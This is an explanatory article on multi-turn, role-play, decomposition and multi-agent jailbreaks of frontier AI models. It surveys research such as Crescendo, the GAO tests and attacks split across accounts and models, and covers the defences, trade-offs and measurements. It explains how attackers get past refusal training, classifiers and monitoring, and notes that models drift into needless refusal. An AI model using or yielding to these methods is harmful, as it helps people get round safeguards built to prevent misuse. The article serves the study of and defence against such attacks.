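# Multi-turn and multi-agent jailbreaks of frontier AI models, and the community that publishes them

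## What a jailbreak is and what it has to get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and yields output they exist to block. Safeguards are all the measures, inside the model and around it, that keep a deployed model from being misused. As of November 2026, the leading models usually refuse when a user directly makes a plainly harmful request, but testers still get past the safeguards over longer exchanges. In July, Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco had obtained information on biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns (a turn is one message and its reply), and that no model resisted fully. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the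 spring and described the tests in *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), all four refused at first, but in under 12 hours each had supplied usable information for planning an attack.

The GAO acknowledged that its tests included too few trials for statistical significance and could not be used to compare the platforms with one another, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four companies say they have since improved their products. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts and counted about a third as refused, a third as redirected towards something less harmful and a third as answered benignly. If that rough count is right,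 very few single answers looked harmful, but the investigators still came away with a plan. To make it, they also drew on outside sources and their own experience.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers stack several kinds of safeguard because they expect each to fail sometimes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement about one of its Claude models, calls this "defence in depth", a term from security. The layers are refusal training, classifiers, monitoring after the fact and limits on access. They differ most in how much of a user's activity each covers.

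Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. After its initial training, a model has broad abilities but no built-in safety rules, so developers train it further. They give it examples of good refusals to imitate and reward it for answers preferred by human raters, or by another AI system applying written principles. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, says that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place, so the model keeps its dangerous knowledge. Whether it refuses depends on whether it recognises a request as the sort it learned to refuse, and it ordinarily has only the current conversation to go on. A model that refuses a direct request may comply once the user rephrases it, breaks it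 into steps or sets it in a different context. Outputs also vary between attempts, as Kumari points out in *Explained*, so a prompt that fails once may work when the user repeats or modifies it. Developers can train harder against each new trick, but the model then starts to produce false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, such as legitimate medical questions.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Some classifiers are ordinary language models prompted to judge the text. Others are trained specifically for the task, so they need less compute to check large volumes of text and can check an answer while the model is still writing it. A linear probe needs even less compute. It checks the model's activations rather than the text, looking for patterns that go with harmful content. Activations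 are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer.

Developers choose how much material a classifier reads. The Frontier Model Forum lists single queries, responses, the conversation history and a user's past interactions among the possible inputs, and reading more takes more computing and adds delay. A filter that reads the whole conversation can detect a gradual drift that a filter checking one message at a time cannot, but it has no access to parts of a request made in another conversation. The Forum notes that attackers can easily get around language models prompted to act as classifiers by splitting a request into benign-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Anthropic partly compensates with a safety margin, setting its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless.

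Monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations and sometimes many accounts. This makes it well suited to catching a request that someone has scattered across them, but only after the user already has the answers. The GAO tests gave some evidence of this layer. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, and that two others removed portions of the chat histories, though the auditors could not tell whether those removals were safety measures or errors.

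Access limits apply to the person rather than the text. A developer may verify users, open some capabilities only to certain customers, or release a model in stages. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity.

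Such a split exists because of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tasks can serve both defenders and attackers. A security professional who tests a client's network with permission does much the same things as an intruder. Anthropic says in its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A transcript seldom establishes either. Identity is hard to check at scale. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it could not verify nationality in real time, as a US export order required. Sorting users by risk can also help a tester. FedScoop reports that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told the GAO that it does not moderate all accounts the same way and that the paid US accounts the investigators had used counted as lower risk.

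### Four ways of spreading a request

A harmless example shows how an attacker can use the gaps between these layers. Suppose a restaurant chain's cooking assistant learned all of the chain's recipes in training, and the chain has told it to keep the house sauce recipe secret. A diner who asks for it directly gets a polite refusal.

The diner can spread the request over several messages, first asking about sauces in general, then building on each of the assistant's replies to move a little closer to the house sauce. This is a multi-turn attack, a jailbreak attempt that runs over several messages of one conversation. Each message looks innocent on its own, but anyone who reads the whole transcript can tell where the conversation is heading.

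Spreading the request over roles means giving the assistant a part to play, such as a character in a story who is free to talk about the sauce. The request may then appear openly in a single message. The fiction affects how the model classifies the request rather than hiding it, so a person or program reading the full text has a fair chance of catching it.

In decomposition, the attacker splits a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere. The diner asks about ingredients one day and cooking times the next, perhaps from a second account, and puts the recipe together at home. No single transcript contains the whole request, so the chain could detect it only by comparing conversations. If the diner has taken some of the questions to a rival's assistant, the chain cannot make that comparison alone.

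In a multi-agent attack, several AI agents or models do the attacker's work. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) The diner hands the job to software. One program talks to the assistant, another judges how close the replies are to what the diner wants, and a third puts together what they collect. Any single conversation may look like one of the cases above, but the diner no longer has to make each attempt personally, so failed attempts take very little patience.

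Real attempts mix these. The GAO withheld its prompts, but Homeland Security News Wire reports that its investigators' techniques included role-play, gradual sequences of small steps, encoding a request, and disguising it as a legitimate one. Encoding and disguise hide a request without necessarily spreading it out, and they can be combined with any of the four.

A test that puts single prompts to a model and counts refusals will miss most failures that develop over several turns. Anthropic made this argument in a paper of 13 November 2026, which Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises. The paper's example is a user who presents a romance scam, bit by bit, as help for a widowed relative looking for a partner. Each question may look harmless, even though the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable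 people. Anthropic therefore runs simulated conversations and fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

The usual measure in such tests is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, for which a judge rules that the safeguards failed. It reached 88% in the Cisco tests, according to Constantin. The rate can depend heavily on whether it counts attempts or requests. A model that complies with each forbidden request once in every twenty tries scores 5% by attempts and 100% by requests.

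### What falls outside the term

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and works against the developer's safeguards. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the user is often the victim. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, and 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which introduces a scoring system for jailbreaks, treats them as synonyms. They are better kept apart because the two attacks need different defences. Refusal training does not cover an injected instruction to forward a file, for example, because forwarding files is an ordinary task and the instruction is a problem only because it came from a third party. The two attacks can also be combined, when the hidden text itself contains a jailbreak.

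Kumari points out that a successful jailbreak does not mean an intruder has entered a company's systems or stolen its data. The immediate result is text when the target is a plain chatbot, but it may be an action when the target is an agent with access to customer records or software tools. Microsoft therefore advises judging an incident by its consequences rather than by the technique.

Retraining a model is another way to get the same output. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can train it further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, harmful retraining can undo safety training quickly, sometimes with only dozens of examples. The user then needs no clever prompting, and because the model runs on their own machines, the developer's classifiers, monitoring and access limits no longer apply.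 Companies that sell retraining as a service are better placed to prevent misuse because they can screen the customer and the data.

System-prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its operator's instructions. People who publish jailbreaks often publish extracted system prompts too. Anthropic does not consider extraction a cybersecurity risk, does not try to prevent it, and publishes its own system prompts. That position suits a company whose prompts contain nothing confidential, but extraction could harm an operator who puts proprietary business information in a system prompt. The GAO's overview of generative AI lists disclosure of such information among the harms that tricking a system can cause.

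### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes three classes by where the output falls relative to what its classifiers block. A minor jailbreak produces output in the safety margin, or sometimes in ambiguous territory, but not the behaviour Anthropic most wants to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific behaviour of that kind, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate because the narrowness limits the attacker. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported until then as minor. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the classification depends on where it draws the line between margin and harm.

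The research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) defines "a wide range" more precisely in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding one with their tools would cost an attacker more than $14,000. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300. A technique could work on half of the requests in a domain and still not count as universal. A model can therefore resist universal jailbreaks and still fail a test like the GAO's, where the investigators needed only one plan from each platform and did not have to show that their method worked on anything else.

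Breadth is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains. Capability gain, or uplift, is how much more someone can do with a jailbreak than with the tools already available. The Frontier Model Forum's grading framework of November 2026 scores it separately from scope (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A universal jailbreak of a weak model may give an attacker nothing that a search engine would not. Anthropic raised this objection to the GAO tests, which had no comparison group working without a model. The GAO concedes that the information was not new, but argues that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. It did not measure the time saved, so the size of the gain remains unknown.

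Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and aims to find the serious ones, with its partners, before malicious users do. One way to do this is red-teaming, which is attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The GAO's tests were not red-teaming in this sense, because the developers did not know about them. The other way is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed delay. Anthropic takes such reports on Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for security researchers. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic also wrote to the GAO in October to ask for any further detail the office could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

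## Role-play and gradual escalation within one conversation

A model may refuse a direct request but answer it inside a story or late in a conversation that began harmlessly. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced such failures to two features of training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Most later explanations build on or challenge theirs.

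### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker looks for a request that puts them in conflict. A request to play a character is normally harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, so the model tends to accept the role. Once it has begun to answer in character, a refusal is an unlikely continuation of the text. The persona prompts that spread in 2023, of which DAN ("Do Anything Now") is the best known, exploited this conflict by casting ChatGPT as a character exempt from its rules.

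Mismatched generalisation happens when a model has abilities that its safety training did not cover. These gaps arise because initial training uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does. Encoded text was the clearest example. GPT-4 could follow requests written in a certain encoding, and it answered some harmful requests in that form that it refused in plain English. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did not have this weakness because it could not follow the encoded requests.

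Wei and colleagues designed attacks to test these ideas. For each of 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, at least one of 28 methods worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. They also ran near-copies of two attacks, with the element meant to cause the conflict neutralised. On GPT-4, the success rate fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other. These controls are good evidence that the conflict matters, at least for those attacks. They are weaker evidence about training, because both models were proprietary, and Wei and colleagues call their confirmation indirect.

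They also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what developers train models of any size to do, and each new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover.

The coverage explanation has since been better tested, because it predicts that safety training on single messages should transfer poorly to conversations and that training on conversations should help. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the first prediction in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They used a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, with "circuit breakers", a defence that retrains a model so that harmful content disrupts its own generation. Earlier work had found that this defence cut the success of various single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated escalation still succeeded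 in 54.2% of attempts, compared with 64.2% on the undefended model. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) supports the second prediction. It reports that safety training on dialogues of up to ten turns made models that handle both images and text considerably safer over several turns without harming their single-turn performance.

There is less evidence on newer kinds of model. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report that attacks on an OpenAI reasoning model succeeded in five of seven harm categories when they combined familiar techniques, up from one, but they used only 70 prompts. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to refine the 2023 account by mapping which kinds of language each training stage covers, but still describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood.

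### The argument for escalation

Wei and colleagues left attacks over several rounds as an open question. In April 2024, Microsoft made public Crescendo, a class of multi-turn attack that starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards restricted content. *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, describes it in full. The argument for why it works is that each reply depends on the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, so a series of small steps can end at an answer the model would have refused to give in one step.

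Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the dependence on context as

$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where $r_t$ is the model's reply to message $q_t$, and $H_{t-1}$ is the history of all earlier messages and replies. This is simply how a chatbot works. What needs evidence is that the history changes whether the model refuses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, kept the final question fixed and altered what came before it. Shuffling the earlier exchanges made the model less likely to comply, although the content was the same, and so did cutting them short. Inserting a refusal also lowered compliance, most of all when it came late or replaced the opening exchange. One result fits badly with the idea that context simply accumulates: the model complied less when it saw the last two exchanges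 than when it saw only the last.

The role of the model's own replies is less clear. According to Microsoft, each step builds on what the model has just written and adds only a small request, so nothing stands out as abnormal. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five successful conversations and blocked the influence of the model's earlier replies on its final answer. In some conversations, the answer then registered inside the model as more harmful. In others, little changed, and the user's messages seemed to have most of the influence.

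They then put the whole conversation into a single user message and got almost the same result, so text that the model had written itself had no special effect on this model. Nothing like a person's sense of commitment is needed to explain the Llama results, although one of the attacks in *MT-JailBench* is named after the foot-in-the-door effect, in which someone who has agreed to a small favour becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. The earlier replies matter as text, and the conversation gets the model to write text that the attacker would otherwise have to write.

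A model's earlier replies can help or hurt in ordinary tasks too. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models keep track of long dialogues, found that leaving out the model's earlier replies reduced drift in one kind of task, while in another, keeping them helped the model respect constraints that were easy to overlook.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that the safeguard's assessment of an answer depends on the earlier conversation. A safeguard that assessed only the answer's content would block the last step however small it was. Bullwinkel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They kept the final, harmful answer from each of their five conversations the same and varied how many earlier turns they gave the model before it. A small classifier, trained on the model's activations, labelled each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer as harmful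 or benign. The share labelled harmful usually fell as the history grew, most sharply when they added the first earlier turn. The classifier had been over 99% accurate on single-turn examples, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have been picking up some difference other than harmfulness. The evidence also comes from only five conversations, with one small model and its hardened version.

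The gradual steps may matter less than the argument implies. Li and colleagues measured an activation pattern associated with refusal in Llama 3 8B. Its value was 2.35 for a direct request, 0.13 after the first turn of their procedure and about zero by the third. However, their procedure starts by giving the model a role, so it combines role-play with escalation, and the other multi-turn attacks they examined left the value clearly positive. They conclude that the role moves the model out of its refusing state in a single jump and that the later conversation keeps it there. If so, role-play and gradual escalation work partly through different mechanisms, and a defence that looks only for slow drift could miss role-play.

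Some of the effect may have little to do with safety. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which examines undesirable behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, cites a finding that task performance drops by 39% on average when instructions arrive over several turns instead of all at once. A model that loses track of a user's instructions in a long conversation might also lose track of its developer's. This drift is not inevitable. In a demonstration in *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 kept to a word limit as conflicting requests about style built up. Llama 3.1 8B began to exceed the limit, but a single reminder brought it back.

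### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first, which gives it a chance to work out where a conversation is heading. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, turning reasoning on raised the scores of all five model families that offered the option, by 7.1 to 14.0 percentage points. The gains were smallest where the right response was to hold back from acting, the skill closest to refusing.

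Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested whether models would keep their correct answers to factual questions when challenged eight times with messages such as expressions of doubt, insults, claims of expertise or a false alternative. Eight of nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, though the differences were modest. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest initial accuracy, at 95%, but changed its answers more often than any other model tested, so initial accuracy evidently did not ensure consistency. The study included no harmful requests, so it bears on escalation only by analogy.

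Reasoning also gives a model more of its own text to build on. *AdvChain* (2025) describes small reasoning models that began working helpfully on a harmless request, briefly expressed doubt about safety, and reasoned from there to a refusal. Helpfulness scores started above 4.5 out of 5 and often fell below 2 in the second half of the reasoning. The researchers selected cases that began well and ended in refusal, so some decline was guaranteed. Still, the cases show that small steps can lead a model towards needless caution as well as towards harm.

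Zhang and colleagues provide the figures closest to the question. Under a tight limit on the number of exchanges, and counting only successes on which three automated judges agreed, Crescendo worked on 67.3% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and 18.3% of those to GPT-5. An attack that uses several AI agents worked on 25.2% of those to GPT-5. GPT-5 is clearly harder to escalate against, but reasoning may not be the cause, because results for commercial models can also reflect classifiers and other safeguards around them. The Cisco tests reported in July 2026 showed that the problem persists.

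### Is it mostly retrying?

A simpler explanation is that multi-turn attacks work because they give an attacker many tries. A model's outputs vary, so one attempt may succeed whatever came before it, and on this view the gradual build-up contributes little.

Zhang and colleagues found that some multi-turn attacks owe much of their success to the number of tries they get. They ran five published methods twice, once with up to 50 exchanges and once with at most ten and no restarts. Three lost much of their success under the tighter limit, including one that fell from 64.8% to 30.8% on GPT-4o. Much of the success that earlier papers credited to cleverer attacks therefore came from longer searches. Crescendo hardly changed on any of the four models, and on GPT-4o it rose slightly, from 74.2% to 79.3%. This is some evidence that Crescendo's success does not come only from extra tries, but ten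 exchanges still allow several, and the comparison included no single-message attack with the same allowance.

A success rate that rises with the number of rounds does not establish that the conversation's history makes the model easier to jailbreak, either. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents and found that 0.32% of attempts had succeeded after one round and 11.43% after fifteen. Fifteen independent tries at the first-round rate would succeed about 5% of the time, but that rate comes from three successes in 945 attempts, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The success rate would also rise if the attacker learned from each failure, even if the model kept no memory of the conversation.

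A better test removes the conversation history but keeps the repeated attempts, and Li, Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B. With the full procedure, the model's safeguards failed 94% of the time. Removing the history lowered that rate by 25.5%, more than removing any other part of the procedure, so about 70% of the requests still succeeded as repeated single messages. The paper presents this as proof that the failures depend on accumulated context, but the result also supports the sceptic, since most of the success remained without that context. The single messages did keep the assigned role and the softened wording, so they were more than plain repetition.

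Shuffling the same earlier exchanges lowers compliance, and so does inserting a refusal. Retrying alone cannot explain either effect, so for this model the conversation history seems to account for some of the compliance, but less than half. The evidence conflicts on whether that history has to arrive in separate turns. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that identical content can produce different outcomes depending on whether it comes in one message or several, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost no difference.

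How the shares divide in current reasoning models is still unknown, and comparing published success rates will not settle it. Rates for single attempts, repeated attempts and whole conversations measure different things, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues, and they can be compared only if the attacks, judges and sampling rules are the same.

### The same conversation, held honestly

An honest person's conversation can naturally follow the pattern of an escalation. A novelist writing about a poisoner may begin with the character, move to the period and setting, and then get to the poison. A nurse may ask what a drug does, then how it interacts with another, then how much is dangerous.

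Training a model to resist role-play attacks can also block legitimate uses of role-play, such as a novelist's. In 2023, Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried. However, it also refused a harmless request placed in the same role-play, and it remained vulnerable to other methods.

Monitoring a model's internal activity does not obviously help detect these attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary creative writing and technical discussion also produce a weak refusal signal, so an alarm based on that signal alone would flag honest users. They suggest watching for a refusal signal that keeps falling while the assigned role increasingly influences the output, a combination they believe does not occur in honest conversations. A developer would want to test this on many fiction-writing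 conversations first, since fiction also assigns roles and builds on them.

*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell such cases apart. It pairs dialogues about an image that share their first two user messages but differ in the third, where only one user turns to something harmful. A model loses marks for refusing too early, too late or not at all. This is a fairer test than counting refusals, because a model that refused everything would fail half of it. The model can still use the difference between the last messages, but a transcript alone can't distinguish an honest user from an attacker who sends exactly the same words.

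The developer then has to decide what the answer may contain, whoever is asking, and this affects the novelist and the nurse differently. A scene can convince readers without a working method, so the model can leave the method out with little harm to the book. But an answer without the actual dose is useless to the nurse. To help her, the developer has to either accept that some people who ask the same question are lying or verify who she is, which moves the decision from the conversation to the access limits around it.

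## Splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts

In a decomposition attack, the attacker assembles the forbidden result outside the model, so the model never has to give an answer that the safeguards exist to block. Even a filter that judged every answer correctly could miss the attack, though it would stop role-play and escalation, because both end in an answer that should be blocked.

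### What counts as decomposition

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, set conditions for the programming tasks in their experiments that also work as a general definition. The service refuses the task when a user asks for it directly, and the attacker cannot complete it without the service. The service would allow each part if it saw that part alone. No single answer completes the task, but the answers together do. If the task needs a set of pieces $I$, and the answer to request $q_i$ supplies the pieces $C(q_i)$, the attacker has succeeded once

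$$I \subseteq C(q_1) \cup C(q_2) \cup \dots \cup C(q_n)$$

although no single $C(q_i)$ contains all of $I$.

The answers are harmful only in combination, so a filter that judges each message separately cannot detect the harm. Making such a filter more accurate would not help, because honest users send the same messages.

Some attacks that involve splitting do not fit this definition. An attacker may break up a forbidden phrase and have the model rejoin it, or may approach a forbidden answer gradually, as in Crescendo. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that in both cases the model still has to write something forbidden, which a filter on its output could catch. In a pure decomposition, the user gets what the safeguards were meant to withhold, even though every safeguard may work as designed. One could argue that this is not a jailbreak at all, because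 no safeguard has to fail.

Researchers usually have a language model split the request, and the resulting parts do not always look harmless. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of 253 tasks for AI agents, checks this by showing each part to three filter models without the rest of the task. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used a different set of questions, reports that GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the parts outright and another 19.2% partially. A partial refusal may protect very little, since a model that expresses concern and then answers half the question has still given the attacker some of the information.

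### One conversation, several accounts, several models

If all the parts are in one conversation, a monitor that reads the whole transcript can detect the attack. Filters that check one message at a time miss it. According to research cited in *TwinGate* (2026), these filters also block too many complicated but legitimate requests.

Spreading the parts over several conversations makes them harder to connect. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of a robot builder who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. These questions share little wording or subject matter, so a search for similar messages might not link them. If they all come from one account, the developer can at least look through that account's history.

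Sun and colleagues prove that when an attacker uses several unconnected accounts, a service cannot tell from the requests alone whether an attack is under way. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a task. They may belong to one attacker who pools the answers, or to three strangers. The service receives the same messages in the same order either way, so any rule it follows will treat the two cases alike. It must either let the attacker succeed or block strangers who did nothing wrong. Reading the model's answers or its internal activity does not help, because both are computed from the same messages. To distinguish the two cases, the service needs other information, such as verified identities.

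Even verifying users' identities is not enough if an attacker sends the parts to different companies' models. The attacker may also run one of the models privately, and then no company has a record of what that model did.

### How much leaks, and what it costs to stop it

Glukhov and colleagues describe the attacker in a decomposition as an inferential adversary. An ordinary jailbreaker tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and either gets it or does not. An inferential adversary tries to become more confident of a forbidden answer, by any route, so success is a matter of degree. For a question with one correct answer, they measure the leakage as

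$$L = p_{\text{after}} \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the attacker gives the correct answer before and after questioning the model. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, here bits.) The logarithm measures how much the probability has grown. The factor in front of it makes a rise from 10% to 90% count for far more than a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold.

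Suppose a model knows a secret word from a list of 16, and its filter bars only naming the word. A guesser starts with one chance in 16, so finding the word takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of information. A truthful answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question, such as whether the word is in the first half of the alphabetical list, halves the number of candidates. Four answers leave one word, and the model has never named it. If leakage is measured as the bits gained so far times the guesser's current chance of naming the word, it is 0.125, 0.5, 1.5 and 4 bits after the four answers. Most of the leakage comes with the last answer, although each answer gives the same one bit of information about the word.

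The developer could make the answers less reliable. If the model flips each one with probability 0.1, an answer carries

$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53$$

bits. Four bits then take at least eight answers, and near certainty takes more. A guesser who stops after four still has a 66% chance of having received four true answers. The noise has roughly doubled the attacker's work, and every honest user now gets one wrong answer in ten without knowing which.

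Glukhov and colleagues' own defence withholds answers at random instead of falsifying them. In the word example, withholding 47% of the answers would reduce the information per question as much as flipping 10% of them. Honest users would get fewer answers but could trust the ones they got.

Glukhov and colleagues' guarantee limits the expected leakage from one question to $\epsilon$. Over $k$ questions in separate conversations, the total is at most $k\epsilon$, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. To keep the total fixed, a developer has to lower $\epsilon$ as $k$ grows, so the model answers less often. If the limit is already restrictive for one question, allowing for twenty means answering about a twentieth as often, including when honest users ask those questions. They also prove that under any defence with this guarantee, the closer an honest user's question is to the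 forbidden one, the less information the model can give that user. The defence would be hard to apply, because the developer would need to know what attackers might already believe and how much they could learn from the most revealing question.

Sun and colleagues calculate the cost in blocked requests. To stop a task, a defender has to block only one of its parts, and the cheapest choice is the part that the fewest honest users want. Let $D$ be the number of honest requests lost by doing this for every task, and $B$ the number the defender is willing to lose. If attackers and honest users both arrive through new accounts and attackers get one try, the lowest possible success rate for attacks on the least protected task is

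$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

so halving the attackers' success costs half of $D$. Their data contained 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. Stopping every task would have meant blocking 1,998 of those requests, or 17.5%. That is a share of the requests that overlap with an attack, which may be a small part of all traffic. The price falls if honest users keep returning through recognisable accounts, since the defender can then be stricter with newcomers, but this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn what gets through. How monitors of whole request sequences perform in practice is a separate matter.

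### Safe models in combination

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested sending the parts to different models. Many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A capable, guarded model will do the difficult part, and a weaker model with few safeguards will do the harmful one.

In the clearest experiment, the task was to write working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 2% of cases. Together they succeeded in 43%. When Llama did both parts of the split task, its rate rose only to 3%, so most of the gain came from combining the two models. The gain was smaller for open models that already succeeded more often alone. Mistral 7B rose from 24% to 50% and Mixtral 8x7B from 25% to 31%.

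Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge these results and another model to write the tasks, and they list both choices as limitations. In a separate experiment with image models, they judged the pictures by eye, without knowing which method had made each one. On one task in that experiment, neither model alone succeeded more than 2% of the time, but the combination succeeded 30% of the time.

Brown and colleagues later made the test harder. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that models with safeguards tended to refuse and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly. A small open-weight model scored 45.3% by splitting each question, putting the parts to GPT-5 and working out an answer from the replies. Its score rose to 50.6% after the researchers trained it to split questions better. Crescendo reached 13.0% on GPT-5.

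Part of that rise comes from the scoring, which counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so GPT-5's replies improved on chance by 20 to 25 points. On o3-mini, an older reasoning model that refused little, decomposition did slightly worse than Crescendo. Splitting a question loses some information, and it made the results worse where models would have answered the whole question anyway. The method is useful to an attacker mainly because it avoids refusals.

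More capable models can also give more useful answers to the harmless-looking parts. Liao and colleagues took 600 harmful goals, used one unguarded model to split them and assemble the answers, and varied only the model that answered the parts. A panel of four language models, with no human experts, judged how useful the assembled results were for the harmful goals. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the panel more often favored results built from larger models' answers.

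They also offer a theoretical reason. Let $R$ be the chance that the model's answers to $k$ parts combine into something forbidden, and $R^*$ the same chance for an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly. Then

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{k\Delta/2}$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the real model falls short of the ideal one on an average answer. As models improve, $\Delta$ shrinks and $R$ has to move closer to $R^*$. This is a danger only if the training data already contain the scattered ingredients, as Liao and colleagues make clear. The bound is also loose. With five parts, it stops ruling anything out once $\Delta$ reaches about 0.6 bits for a whole answer, and a long answer could easily exceed that. The experiment is the better evidence.

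### Textbook knowledge and the problem of assembly

A sceptic can accept that decomposition gets past the safeguards and still doubt that it makes the attacker much more capable. On this view, if the parts are textbook knowledge, a model that supplies them adds little to what a library offers. Assembling them correctly takes expertise, and someone who had that expertise would hardly need the model.

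Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues provide the best test of the claim about textbooks in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026). They trained an open-weight model on a guarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested it on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. As in ordinary decomposition, no single answer is harmful, but here the answers become training data, and the attacker no longer needs the guarded model after training.

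Training Llama 3.3 70B on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers closed 38.8% of the performance gap between Llama and Claude without safeguards. Training it on school and undergraduate chemistry textbooks, or on answers it had written itself, gave little or no improvement. Llama's own answers had the same question-and-answer form as Claude's, so form alone does not explain the gain. Answers about inorganic chemistry, similar in length and style, closed only about 11% of the gap. For these tasks, the guarded model therefore supplied something that introductory textbooks did not, though specialist literature may contain it.

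Blocking such answers means refusing many harmless questions. A demonstration system with strict classifiers refused 99.92% of the researchers' harmless questions about making chemicals. They still obtained a similar gain from harmless questions that it did answer.

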